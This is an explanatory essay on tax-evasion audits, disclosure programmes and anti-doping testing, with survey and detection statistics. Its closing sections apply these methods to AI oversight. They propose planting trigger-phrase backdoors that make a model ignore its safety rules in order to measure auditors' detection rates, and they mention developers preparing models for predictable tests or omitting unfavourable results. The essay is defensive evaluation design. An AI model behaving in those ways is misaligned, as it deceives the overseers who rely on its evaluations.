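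Colombia had a similar shock halfway through its own disclosure programme, when journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak of records from a law firm that set up offshore companies. Researchers compared Colombians named in the leak with others who were not. *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia's elite to own up*, by ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the leak, reports that the leak caused a ninefold increase in disclosures. ICIJ has an interest in that finding, but the research later appeared in an economics journal as *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021). The paper estimates that two-fifths of the wealthiest 0.01% of Colombians evaded tax, and that these evaders hid a third of their wealth offshore.

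A reporting system can expose nearly everyone each year, unlike a leak, which exposes some people once. An automatic exchange of bank data between national tax authorities took effect in Switzerland in 2017, and the Swiss received the first data from abroad in autumn 2018. According to *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (Baselgia, 2026), seven in ten users of the Swiss tax amnesty came forward because of that exchange. Baselgia puts their number at 107,000, or 2% of all taxpayers, and the assets they revealed at 42.3 billion Swiss francs. Their declared wealth rose by about half and stayed higher in later years. The exchange barely affected confessions in North Rhine-Westphalia, which went from 38.5 a month in late 2016 to 40.2 in early 2017. Residents there had already faced the risk of exposure through stolen data for seven years, so perhaps most of those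 who could be frightened into confessing had done so.

Even successful campaigns left a great deal of money hidden. The accounts that Americans disclosed in 2009 because of the crackdown held about $100 billion. Americans had around $1,000 billion offshore at the time, though some of it was properly declared. Johannesen and colleagues cite studies showing that other evaders moved their money to less cooperative countries or put it behind shell companies. Reducing the penalty for those who confess can also encourage the original offence. Langenmayr (2014) found that the American programme increased evasion, as the theory of self-reporting predicts when an authority discounts the penalty, although in her model such programmes still raise revenue overall. Bethmann and Kvasnicka reject her estimate of how much revenue Germany gained, but that dispute does not affect her finding about evasion.

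### Athletes' filings and confessions

A tester who visits an athlete also checks the athlete's location filing. If the athlete is elsewhere during the hour given in the filing, the filing was wrong. A location filing is therefore much easier to verify than a tax return, but only on days when a tester visits. In June 2007 the Danish cyclist Michael Rasmussen told the authorities that he was in Mexico when he was training in Italy. The evidence against his filing came from a television commentator and former rider who happened to recognise him on the road there. In July his team withdrew him from the Tour de France while he was leading it.

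Only a third failure within 12 months counts as a violation, so an athlete can deliberately miss two tests. Suppose that testers visit ten times a year and that a doping athlete would test positive on one day in ten. If the athlete didn't answer the door on those days, they would reach three missed tests in only about 7% of years. An agency would make this tactic much less effective by sending testers back the next morning.

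Athletes also declare medical needs. An athlete who needs a banned drug to treat an illness applies for a "therapeutic use exemption", and a panel of doctors decides from the athlete's medical file whether the treatment is necessary and whether it would do more than restore normal health. The doctor who wrote the file is the third party here, and the arrangement fails if that doctor helps the athlete cheat. When Lance Armstrong tested positive for a corticosteroid at the 1999 Tour de France, his team produced a prescription for a skin cream. The US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case against him included testimony that the prescription was backdated.

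Athletes who have doped can also confess in return for a shorter ban. The standard ban for intentional doping is four years, and Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* confirms that next year's rules keep it. Under the 2021 Code, an athlete who confesses before any test or investigation, when no other evidence exists, can have the ban cut by up to half. An athlete who admits the violation within 20 days of being charged serves three years.

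These discounts give an undetected doper little reason to confess. An athlete who confesses is banned for at least two years, while one who stays silent is banned for three years if caught, so confessing shortens the expected ban only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. Few dopers can face odds that high, given how rarely tests come back positive. An athlete who confesses also loses results, prize money and reputation.

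From January 2027, the reduction for late admissions will extend to athletes facing bans of less than four years, according to the law firm Global Sports Advocates. They will get 25% off for admitting a violation within 20 days of the charge, so a two-year ban for missed tests would become 18 months. This should avoid many hearings, but it also reduces the penalty for getting caught, which weakens the incentive to confess earlier. If an unprompted confession would halve a two-year ban, confessing will shorten the expected ban only when the chance of detection is above 67%, up from 50% without the late reduction.

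Helping investigators can earn a larger reduction. The 2021 Code allows an anti-doping body to suspend up to three-quarters of a ban in return for substantial assistance against others, and the 2027 Code widens the kinds of help that count. Several of Armstrong's former teammates testified against him and served six months, when the usual ban was two years. This discount directly counters collusion by giving each person who shares a secret a reason to reveal it first. But the teammates spoke after federal investigators had begun questioning people, and Armstrong confessed in January 2013, three months after the agency published its evidence.

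Other well-known confessions came when confessing carried little risk. Bjarne Riis, who won the Tour in 1996, admitted in 2007 that he had used EPO. A former team masseur had just described the doping in a book, and the eight-year limit on punishing it had passed. Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often dopers confess, because an unknown athlete's confession would get little attention. If the estimates from the anonymous survey at two athletics championships in 2011 are roughly right, about a thousand of the 2,167 athletes questioned had doped in the previous year. Nowhere near that many confessions followed, so the share of dopers who come forward unprompted must be very small.

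### When self-reports were accurate

Denmark and Ecuador both had third-party records, but only Denmark got accurate returns. The Danish records covered nearly everything that determined a person's tax, and taxpayers saw them before filing. Ecuador's records covered revenue but only some costs, came into use years after the returns were filed, and had little legal force. Third-party records therefore have to cover the whole calculation, or at least every item that could offset a correction. The authority must also be able to act when a return doesn't match the records.

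The person keeping the second record needs a reason not to join in the lie. Employers usually have one, but a cash customer or a loyal team doctor may not. Where no second record existed, disclosure became common only when evaders had a specific reason to expect one soon, such as a stolen customer list or a new duty on banks. General warnings can also work, as the Danish letters did, but they came from an authority that could audit anyone it named.

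In all these cases the people reporting also knew the truth. An AI developer likewise knows whether it ran a test, and an outside company that supplied the computing power or the testers might hold a matching record. But even the developer may be unable to confirm a claim about what a model cannot do, and no second record exists for such a claim until somebody else tests the model.

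## Random audits and drug tests

Where nobody keeps an independent record, an authority has to examine people itself. It cannot examine everyone all the time, so it has to choose whom to check and how much warning to give them.

### Choosing the subject and the moment

Tax auditors and drug testers can choose subjects at random, or they can run risk-targeted checks on subjects who look suspicious, such as a restaurant with oddly low takings or a runner whose times have improved abruptly. They can do either kind of check with or without warning.

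| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by chance | IRS research audit of a random return | Visit to an athlete drawn by lot |
| Chosen by risk | Ordinary audit of a suspicious return | Visit to an athlete after a tip-off |

Tax authorities can usually announce an audit a few weeks ahead without losing much evidence, because the taxpayer has already filed the return, and bank statements and invoices last for years. Many drugs leave the body within days, so a drug tester who gives notice may find nothing.

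Random checks deter cheating because everyone in the pool runs some risk of being checked, however respectable they look. They also measure how common a problem is, because a random sample resembles the population it comes from. If auditors find errors in 30% of randomly chosen returns, then about 30% of all returns contain errors of the kind that auditors can find. If they checked only suspicious returns and found errors in 80% of them, they would learn almost nothing about the rest.

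The UK randomly audits people who file their own tax returns. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), about one in three of these audits brings in extra tax, and in transport and hospitality more than half of the tax owed goes unreported. In a 2019 policy article, the economist Arun Advani writes that 2% of people who file their own returns owe most of the missing £7.4 billion. An authority that audited only the returns it already distrusted could not have known how concentrated the missing tax was.

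### What drug tests find

WADA's latest worldwide figures, published in December 2025, cover 2024. Laboratories analysed about 298,000 samples that year, and roughly 2,300 were positive. Both counts are estimates based on published totals and rates. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* gives 288,865 samples for 2023, of which 0.80% were positive, and Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year* reports a 3.2% increase in samples in 2024. The 2024 positive rate was 0.78%, a WADA figure quoted in *Activity Report 2025* (2026) from AFLD, the French anti-doping agency.

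A positive sample is not yet a violation, since the athlete may have a medical exemption. Sanctioned violations amount to roughly 60% of positives, according to *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*.

The share of positives also depends on whether one counts samples or athletes. Lauritzen and Solheim (2024), in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, give the example of twenty athletes who provide 200 samples in a year, of which one is positive. That is 0.5% of the samples but 5% of the athletes. Lauritzen and Solheim, who work for Norway's anti-doping agency, want WADA to publish the number of athletes tested as well.

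Comparisons between countries are no easier to interpret. The Express Tribune's *WADA flags India as world's leading sports drug offender again* (2025) reports that India's anti-doping agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples in 2024, or about 3.6%. National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report* gives 0.2% for China. Indian athletes may dope more, or Indian testers may choose their targets better. Readers cannot tell which from the published figures, because they mix random tests with targeted ones.

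Lauritzen and Solheim report that between 2012 and 2019 the number of anti-doping samples rose by 35%, from 206,391 to 278,047, while positives rose by only 6%, from 2,549 to 2,702. They suggest that the extra tests may have deterred athletes from doping. But the share of positives would also have fallen if agencies had spent the extra tests on low-risk athletes, or if dopers had become better at avoiding detection.

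Tests for EPO and similar drugs show the opposite trend. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, laboratories ran 36,218 of these tests in 2015 and found 46 positives. In 2024 they ran 67,386 and found 149. Tests less than doubled while positives more than tripled. Better laboratory methods, better targeting or more doping could each explain the faster rise in positives.

### The chance of catching a doper in a year

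A short calculation explains why the yield is so low. Suppose that a doping athlete has detectable traces of a drug on a share w of the days in a year, and that on such a day the test has sensitivity s. One test on a random day then catches the athlete with probability s·w. The athlete escapes n such tests with probability (1 − s·w)^n, so the chance of getting caught at least once is

1 − (1 − s·w)^n

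If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9, a doping athlete has detectable traces on 5% of days (about 18 days a year), and the agency tests the athlete six times, each test has a 4.5% chance of catching the athlete. The chance of escaping all six is 0.955^6, or about 76%, so the agency catches about 24% of dopers. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share of dopers caught in a year |
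|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The laboratory never misses a trace | 26% |
| Twelve tests instead of six | 42% |
| Traces on 10% of days instead of 5% | 43% |
| Tester picks days with three times the usual chance of traces | 58% |
| Athlete can foresee four of the six tests | 9% |

Perfectly accurate laboratory analysis would barely improve detection, because almost all missed doping cases come from testing on the wrong day. Doubling the detection window would help as much as doubling the number of tests.

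Catching 90% of dopers would take about 50 tests per athlete a year. Lauritzen and Solheim cite a similar estimate of 16 to 50 tests to find every case, and they consider that much testing ethically questionable and unaffordable. Actual programmes are much smaller. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes in 2025, an average of three each. Even if every sample came from a separate visit, three tests would catch only 13% of dopers on the assumptions above.

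The formula assumes that athletes cannot predict when they will be tested. Competition dates are public, and an athlete who knows the date of a test only has to be free of traces on that day. For such a test, w is effectively zero, and repeating the test does not help. An annual test on a published date would work if traces lasted a year, but the shorter the window, the more surprise matters. World Aquatics had 76% of its samples collected outside competition for this reason. A safety test that an AI developer can predict has a similar weakness if the developer can prepare the model for it.

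Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false positive. If a test had 99% specificity, testing six times a year would wrongly flag about 6% of innocent athletes. Laboratories must have a lower false positive rate in practice, since fewer than 1% of all samples test positive, including true positives. They achieve this partly by accepting that they will miss more doping. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that drug tests often prioritize specificity over sensitivity.

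A low chance of detection may still deter athletes. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that sanctions become a credible threat once athletes put the chance of punishment at 30% or more. On the figures above, an agency would need eight tests a year for the chance to actually be that high, though athletes may believe it is with fewer. They also cite studies finding that athletes who undergo regular tests are more likely to feel deterred, while athletes who think the tests don't work are not. Nobody has established how many tests are enough. Lauritzen and Solheim argue that if seven tests a year deterred as well as fifteen, an agency should stop at seven unless it has specific information about the athlete.

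Surprise visits can also expose a problem without a positive sample. In Luxembourg, every sample in 2024 was negative, but testers failed to find athletes eleven times, and the national agency suspended two people for breaking the location rules (Chronicle.lu, *ALAD reports 100% negative anti-doping results in 2024*). Those two may have been avoiding tests or may just have been disorganised.

### Testing the same sample years later

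Anti-doping bodies can still detect doping after an event by retesting stored samples. Early testing from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics found few positives. *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies* lists 14 positives among 4,770 samples from Beijing and 11 among 5,062 from London as of 2013, including the first retests.

Laboratories then learned to detect breakdown products of anabolic steroids that stay in the body much longer than those they had tested for before. In 2016 the International Olympic Committee retested 454 Beijing samples, concentrating on athletes who might compete in Rio that summer, and about 30 were positive. By the time the programmes ended, re-analysis had produced about 65 positives from Beijing and 73 from London, and many medals had been reallocated. Because officials chose many of the samples by risk, these totals are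 not an estimate of how many Olympians had doped, but they show that a negative test in 2008 or 2012 was weak evidence that an athlete had not doped.

The ITA collected 6,130 samples from 39% of the athletes at the 2024 Paris Games and will keep them for up to ten years, according to The Star's *Four per cent increase* (2024). An athlete deciding whether to dope now has to guess what laboratories will be able to find in 2034. But storing a sample doesn't help if the athlete's body had cleared every trace of the drug before the tester arrived, because later tests will find nothing either.

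Delay also weakens the punishment. Lauritzen and Solheim list speed as one of the conditions for deterrence, along with certainty and severity. An athlete who loses a medal eight years later may already have profited from it and retired, and the rightful winner has missed the podium.

### What an audit changes afterwards

Tax researchers can measure deterrence more directly than anti-doping researchers, by comparing randomly audited taxpayers with similar ones who were not audited. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023), the largest British study, used a random audit programme covering more than 53,000 returns. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for five years afterwards. According to the IFS, an audit raised an average of £830 directly and a further £1,230 through the change in reporting, so about 60% of the money came later.

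Only taxpayers whose audits had uncovered errors changed their reporting, and the change lasted longer for stable sources of income than for volatile ones. Advani and colleagues attribute this to what the tax authority learns from an audit. Once an audit has shown that a landlord collects £12,000 a year in rent, a return showing £5,000 the next year would stand out. A trader's profits can fall for many honest reasons, so knowing last year's true figure is less useful for checking this year's return. General fear of the authority would not explain why people whose returns had been correct reacted so little.

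American studies found similar effects. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* cites a study of IRS data by DeBacker and colleagues (2018), in which audits raised reported wages by 0.4% over three years and self-employment income by 7.5%. As in the Danish experiment, audits mainly changed the income that nobody else reports. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated that later compliance brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself. With that effect included, an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners raised more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

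An audit that finds no extra tax due can lead people to report less income afterwards, rather than more. Beer and colleagues (2020) found this among self-employed Americans. Some may have been overpaying out of caution, and others may have learned that the examiner had missed something.

In a 1995 experiment, Minnesota's tax authority wrote to about 1,700 randomly chosen taxpayers before they filed, warning them that it would closely examine their returns (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001). Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter reported more than those who did not, especially if they had business income that was easy to hide. High earners who received it reported less than those who did not.

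Slemrod and colleagues suggested that wealthy taxpayers, who often have professional advisers, treated the return as an opening bid. If an audit is certain but will probably find only some of what is missing, a taxpayer may do better by starting low and conceding a little. The experiment included few high earners, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the simple model of evasion, in which a higher chance of an audit always makes cheating less attractive. That model assumes that an audit finds everything the taxpayer has hidden.

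### Evasion that auditors could not see

Random audits in the United States long seemed to show that the very rich were fairly honest about their taxes. Evasion in the audit data rose with income up to the 99th percentile and then fell sharply, according to *Tax Evasion by the Wealthy*, an early draft by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2020). UNC Tax Center's *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* explains that the usual correction for evasion examiners overlook rested on an assumption that the corrected results either included nearly all evasion or missed it equally at every level of income.

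The researchers, two of whom worked at the IRS, tested this by looking at the few Americans who disclosed foreign accounts after the 2009 crackdown and had been randomly audited shortly before. In more than nine out of ten of these lengthy audits, the examiner had not discovered that the taxpayer had any foreign account to report.

They found a similar weakness with "pass-through" businesses, such as partnerships, which generally pay no income tax themselves. Their owners report the profits on their own tax returns. An examiner auditing an owner sees a single figure for that person's share of the profit. To find out whether the business invented expenses, the examiner would also have to audit the business, and sometimes a chain of other businesses that own it, which seldom happened in random audits of individuals.

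Guyton and colleagues estimated in a 2021 draft that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, disputed the estimates for top earners. In a reply, Reck, Risch and Zucman repeated their main finding that random audits substantially underestimate evasion among top earners. The latest version of the paper, *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025), keeps that conclusion and applies it to recent random audits.

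Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which good concealment has a fixed cost. Suppose that setting up an offshore structure costs $50,000 and makes evasion invisible, that the audit rate is 10%, and that an evader who is caught pays the tax plus a 75% penalty. Without the structure, each dollar of evaded tax costs the evader an average of 17.5 cents in tax and penalties, so the structure saves money for anyone evading more than about $286,000 in tax. If the audit rate were 1%, the threshold would be about $2.9 million. The rich evade enough to justify the expense, and their relatively high audit rates give them more reason to pay it. More frequent audits of the same quality would push some of them to use concealment that auditors can't detect.

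Random selection doesn't correct for evasion that examiners can't detect, because it only determines whose returns they examine. Suppose that, of 10,000 taxpayers, 1,000 evade in ways that examiners detect 90% of the time and another 500 evade in ways that they never detect. A random audit of 1,000 returns would find about 90 evaders, giving an estimated evasion rate of 9% when the true rate is 15%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it, since auditing all 10,000 would find about 900 evaders, which is still 9%.

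An examiner who never opens a partnership's books will miss the same evasion every year, so repeating the audit doesn't help either. In the formula for repeated tests, s is then zero, so the chance of detection is zero for any n. Repeated drug tests do raise the chance of detection, because a tester who visits an athlete on the wrong day may come on the right day next time. But they can't catch athletes who use a substance that no laboratory can identify. If half of all dopers used such a substance, the six tests would catch 12% of dopers instead of 24%, and even daily tests would never catch more than half.

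### How much to leave to chance

Targeted audits bring in far more immediate revenue than random ones. Advani estimates that a targeted British audit returns £10,000 to £15,000, four to six times its cost, which implies a cost of about £2,500. A random audit brings in about £2,060, even counting five years of better reporting, so it loses money if it costs as much as a targeted one. Most random audits also fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

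Lauritzen and Solheim make the same case for sport. When the aim is to catch dopers, they would have agencies collect fewer samples if necessary and spend the money on intelligence, including tip-offs, performance data and information from the police. They would cut some tests in low-risk sports and on athletes with long clean records. They would also count preventive tests separately from tests intended to catch dopers, so that the hit rate for the second group would be informative.

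Choosing whom to check by past record has a weakness, because athletes who dope skilfully have clean records, as did the taxpayers whose foreign accounts the random audits missed. A risk score built on past detections directs testers towards the kinds of breach they already know how to find. The hit rate then looks excellent while other breaches go unexamined, and anyone who works out what triggers a check can avoid the trigger. Choosing some checks at random keeps everyone's risk of being checked above zero, and it sometimes reveals a breach the authority had no reason to look for. The IRS uses its random audits partly to update the formula that scores ordinary returns for audit.

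That share can be small in a large population. Estimating a violation rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 random checks, whether the country has one million taxpayers or a hundred million. With so few frontier AI companies, inspectors would have to randomly select records, dates or tests instead of companies.

Selecting returns by targeting or at random doesn't make up for a shallow audit. A tax authority could take a small random subset of its audits and trace the income all the way through partnerships and foreign banks, which would be too expensive to do in every case. Comparing those results with ordinary audits of the same returns would let it estimate what its examiners normally miss, without waiting for a leak or a wave of confessions.

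## Estimating how much goes undetected

A low rate of positive drug tests can mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do, and an agency can't tell which from its own results. To judge its programme, the agency needs a separate estimate of prevalence, from a method that doesn't miss doping for the same reasons the tests do.

### The birthday question

Athletes know whether they have doped, but they have good reason to lie about it. In 1965 Warner proposed a way around this problem called "randomised response". It adds chance to every answer, so nobody can tell what any one person has admitted, but researchers can still estimate the rate for the whole group. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used a later version of the method at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics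 in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew and kept the choice secret. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of the month, the athlete answered Question A, which asked whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. If it fell on the 11th or later, the athlete answered Question B, which asked whether they had "knowingly violated anti-doping regulations by using a prohibited substance or method" in the previous 12 months. Both questions appeared on one tablet screen, with a single pair of buttons for "yes" and "no".

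The researchers could not see which question an athlete was answering, but they knew roughly how many athletes should be answering each. About a third of dates fall in the first ten days of a month, and about half of birthdays fall in the first half of the year. If λ is the share of athletes who press "yes" and π is the share who have doped, then

λ = (2/3)π + (1/3)(1/2)

and therefore

π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

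In Daegu, 45.8% of the 1,202 athletes, or about 550, pressed "yes", according to the study's *Appendix* (2017). About 401 athletes should have been answering the birthday question, and about 200 of them would have pressed "yes" whether or not they had doped. The other 350 "yes" answers came from the roughly 801 athletes answering the doping question, which gives a doping rate of 43.6% using unrounded figures. In Doha, 54.7% pressed "yes", and the same calculation gives a doping rate of 57.1%.

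Disguising answers makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error about one and a half times that of a direct question. It also protects athletes only partly. On the Daegu figures, about four in five of the athletes who pressed "yes" had doped, so a "yes" was suspicious, although nobody could use it to prove that a particular athlete had doped.

Drug testers at the same events found 2 positives among 440 athletes in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 among 670 in Doha (3.6%).

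Athletes who ignored the instructions could have made the survey estimates too high or too low. If one in five dopers who reached Question B pressed "no", the true rate in Daegu was about 55%. But athletes had to press "yes" twice to reach the questions, and some in a hurry may have kept pressing it. If 20% did so, the true rate there was 23%, and if 30% did, it was 9%. Ulrich and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates without the fastest 30% of respondents. The estimates fell to 31% in Daegu and 49% in Doha, and removing more people lowered them only a little further. The researchers concluded that at least 30% of athletes in Daegu and 45% in Doha had doped in the past year.

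### The dispute over the 2011 figures

The same team tried a second method, the "single sample count", at both events. Each athlete read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so on average two of the four would be true, and any excess over two in the average count would come from doping. The answers "0" and "5" shared a button so that a doper for whom all five statements were true would not be exposed.

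There was no surplus. The average count in Daegu was about 1.8, which taken at face value would mean that a negative number of athletes had doped, so some athletes must have reported too low a number. Too many athletes also pressed the shared button. One in sixteen (about 6%) should have pressed it regardless of how many had doped, but 13% did in Daegu and 8% in Doha.

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, corrected for this by assuming that some athletes had ignored the statements and picked at random from the three lowest options. On that assumption, they estimated that 21.2% had doped in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha, with wide margins of error (10% to 33% for Daegu and 2% to 19% for Doha). A version of the model with no doping fitted the Doha answers better, but they rejected it as unlikely.

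They also suggested that the birthday question might have inflated the figure. In countries where many births go unrecorded, officials often enter 1 January on forms. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would have answered Question A, always with "yes". This probably explains only part of the gap. By the formula above, it would explain the whole difference between 43.6% and 21.2% in Daegu only if more than a fifth of the athletes had thought of such a person, and the whole difference between 57.1% and 10.6% in Doha only if about two-fifths had. Athletes could also have avoided the doping question by choosing a convenient birthday. That would have pulled the estimate towards 50%, so it cannot explain a figure above 50%, as Petróczi and colleagues acknowledge.

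*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) makes a strong reply by comparing the two methods' estimates of vitamin, mineral and herbal supplement use among the athletes in Doha. The athletes had little reason to hide this use. The birthday method gave an estimate of 70% for the past year, close to the average in a review of other studies, while the single sample count gave 8.6%. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question, but they also report that about 37% of 653 forms filled in at drug tests listed such products taken in just the previous few days.

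Ulrich and colleagues then fitted a different model to the same counts. It accounted for the possibility that athletes, who had to keep a running total in their heads, might lose track of some true statements. Under this model, an estimated minimum of 37% had doped in Daegu and 40% in Doha, and at least 55% in Doha had used supplements. If athletes left out doping about as often as they left out birthdays, the figures would be 49%, 53% and 73%.

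Neither model fits much better overall, since one does better in Daegu and the other in Doha. Even a good fit would not show that a model's estimate is right. Ulrich and colleagues generated answers for 1,000 imaginary athletes, 55% of whom doped and all of whom undercounted. The 2022 model matched the answers closely but estimated that 11% had doped.

Each side was defending its own method. Ulrich led the birthday survey, and Petróczi, who had also worked on it, helped invent the single sample count. The supplement figures support the birthday question, although the hasty "yes" answers make "at least 30%" a safer reading for Daegu than 43.6%. The dispute matters more for some events than for others. The table applies each estimate to the tested athletes, assuming they doped as often as everyone else.

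| Event and survey method | Estimated doping rate | Implied dopers among those tested | Positive tests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, birthday question | 43.6% | 192 of 440 | 2 | 1% |
| Daegu, single sample count | 21.2% | 93 of 440 | 2 | 2% |
| Doha, birthday question | 57.1% | 383 of 670 | 24 | 6% |
| Doha, single sample count | 10.6% | 71 of 670 | 24 | 34% |

Because detection windows are short, nobody should expect testing to catch close to 100% of the past year's dopers. But by either survey's estimate, testers in Daegu missed about 98% of them. In Doha, testers missed two-thirds by one survey's estimate and nearly all by the other's.

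### What other surveys found

Asking about doping indirectly can greatly increase how many athletes admit it. In a study of 480 top junior athletes in Germany, 6.8% admitted doping when asked indirectly and 0.2% in a standard survey, according to *Studies on doping among German top athletes*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE. The researchers assigned athletes to the two versions at random. Petróczi and colleagues report that 0.81% of official drug tests of German athletes were positive, so the direct question revealed even less doping than testing did. Both versions of the survey put illegal drug use at about 7%, apparently because the athletes felt able to admit that openly, but not doping.

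Direct questions worked better in a later American survey, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. In spring 2020, 1,398 athletes answered anonymous questions about each class of banned substance. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using at least one in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. By comparison, the US Anti-Doping Agency sanctioned about 1% of the athletes it tested in 2021. Much of the reported use was cannabis during competition, which 4.2% of athletes admitted. Only 2.9% reported using anything from a class that includes substances or methods used mainly for doping.

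Inconsistent answers are a serious problem when the true rate is low, because a few non-users who press the wrong button can outnumber the real users. In the American survey, 1.2% of athletes reported taking anabolic agents in response to at least one of two questions, but only 0.1% did so in response to both.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, the first meta-analysis of indirect surveys, combined 34 studies. Its pooled estimate was that 14.3% of competitive athletes had doped in the past year, according to a review by Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026), *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*. Individual estimates ranged from 0% to 57.1%. In the few studies that checked, nearly 29% of respondents on average had not followed the instructions. The review recommends treating such figures as "bounded indicators",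 not exact rates. The pooled figure is also a poor guide to doping prevalence at a world championship, because many of the athletes in these studies competed at lower levels and had less to gain from doping.

### Estimates from blood and bank records

Two other methods do not depend on honest answers. One measures how far doping has shifted the blood values of a whole group, even if no single sample proves anything. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analysed 3,683 blood samples from all the athletes at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. They combined seven measurements from each sample, such as haemoglobin concentration, into one score. They then simulated the range of scores if nobody doped and if everybody took small doses of EPO, and measured how far the real scores had moved from the first range towards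 the second. If the average score were 0 without doping and 1 with it, a group averaging 0.18 would have an estimated doping rate of 18%.

An estimated 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 (confidence interval 14% to 22%), compared with 15% in 2013 (12% to 19%). The researchers had expected a fall because athletics adopted the Athlete Biological Passport in 2011, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The estimates for some national teams changed far more. One fell from 74% to 9% and another from 89% to 25%, although neither team had more than 31 endurance athletes in either year.

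The method needs assumptions of its own. No group of athletes was certain to be clean, so Faiss and colleagues had to simulate a clean group. Altitude training also affects the blood, so they had to guess how many athletes had done it before the 2011 event. The 2013 values were systematically lower than those from 2011, and the researchers corrected for this. The 2013 values came from the Moscow laboratory, whose accreditation WADA withdrew in 2016 after investigators found that it had covered up positive tests.

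Petróczi and colleagues see the 18% as support for their own 21.2%. But the 18% covers only blood doping by endurance athletes, while the survey asked all athletes about every banned substance and method. The 18% would also be consistent with a total of 44% if many athletes used other drugs.

Economists have used leaked bank records in a similar way. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched customer lists leaked from offshore financial institutions, including HSBC's Swiss private bank, to Scandinavian tax and wealth records to see how rich the holders of hidden accounts were. Hidden wealth was heavily concentrated among the very richest. The economists estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the tax they owed, whereas random audits had found less than 5% at every level of wealth.

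Their estimate agrees with the American evidence that random audits miss foreign accounts. It depends on the customers in the leak being similar to those of other offshore banks, and on a separate estimate of how much wealth Scandinavians hold offshore. Its great advantage is that the evidence did not come from tax examiners, so it could include evasion they didn't know how to find.

### Surveys and planted faults for AI

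A regulator can't rely on leaks, but an outside body could survey AI developers' staff using indirect questions. It should ask about employees' own experiences, such as whether a manager had told them in the past year to leave an unfavourable test result out of a report. If it asked whether they knew of any such case, it would count the same incident once for each employee who had heard about it.

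The survey would need many respondents. With the athletes' birthday design and a true rate of 5%, 100 respondents would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 3,500 respondents. Unless a single company had thousands of relevant staff, the survey would have to pool staff from several companies, and it would then provide little information about any one of them.

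It would also need a better design than the one used in 2011. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) tested such a design in three online studies in Britain, reported in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer*. Respondents memorise a number from one list and then see a second list. They consider whether the number is in the second list and whether they have done the sensitive thing, and report only whether the two answers match. Neither report looks like a confession, and the researchers know the exact chance that the number reappears, so they do not have to rely on birthdays.

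Sayed and colleagues also split respondents into two groups with different chances of seeing the number again. If everyone follows the instructions, both groups should give the same estimate, so a gap suggests that some people did not. They found little evidence of a gap. However, the check misses respondents who understand the design well enough to choose the safer answer, because they distort both groups' estimates equally. AI developers' staff would probably be better than most people at working out which answer is safer. The survey should therefore include a sensitive question whose true rate the researchers know from another source.

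Employees can report only what they know, so a survey suits claims about procedure. For claims about a model, an outside body could instead plant known faults and count how many a checker finds. WADA does something like this when it sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, some disguised as athletes' samples.

For AI, someone other than the checker might prepare 20 copies of a model, each with a fault trained into it, such as ignoring its safety rules whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The checker would examine them alongside clean copies without knowing which were which. If it found 12 of the 20, its sensitivity to faults of that kind would be about 60%. False alarms on the clean copies would show its specificity. With both figures, the body could correct the checker's results on real models:

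prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a test with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 4.9% of cases, the true prevalence is (4.9% − 1%) ÷ (40% − 1%), or 10%. This correction requires accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and 20 planted faults are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Finding 12 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to 81%.

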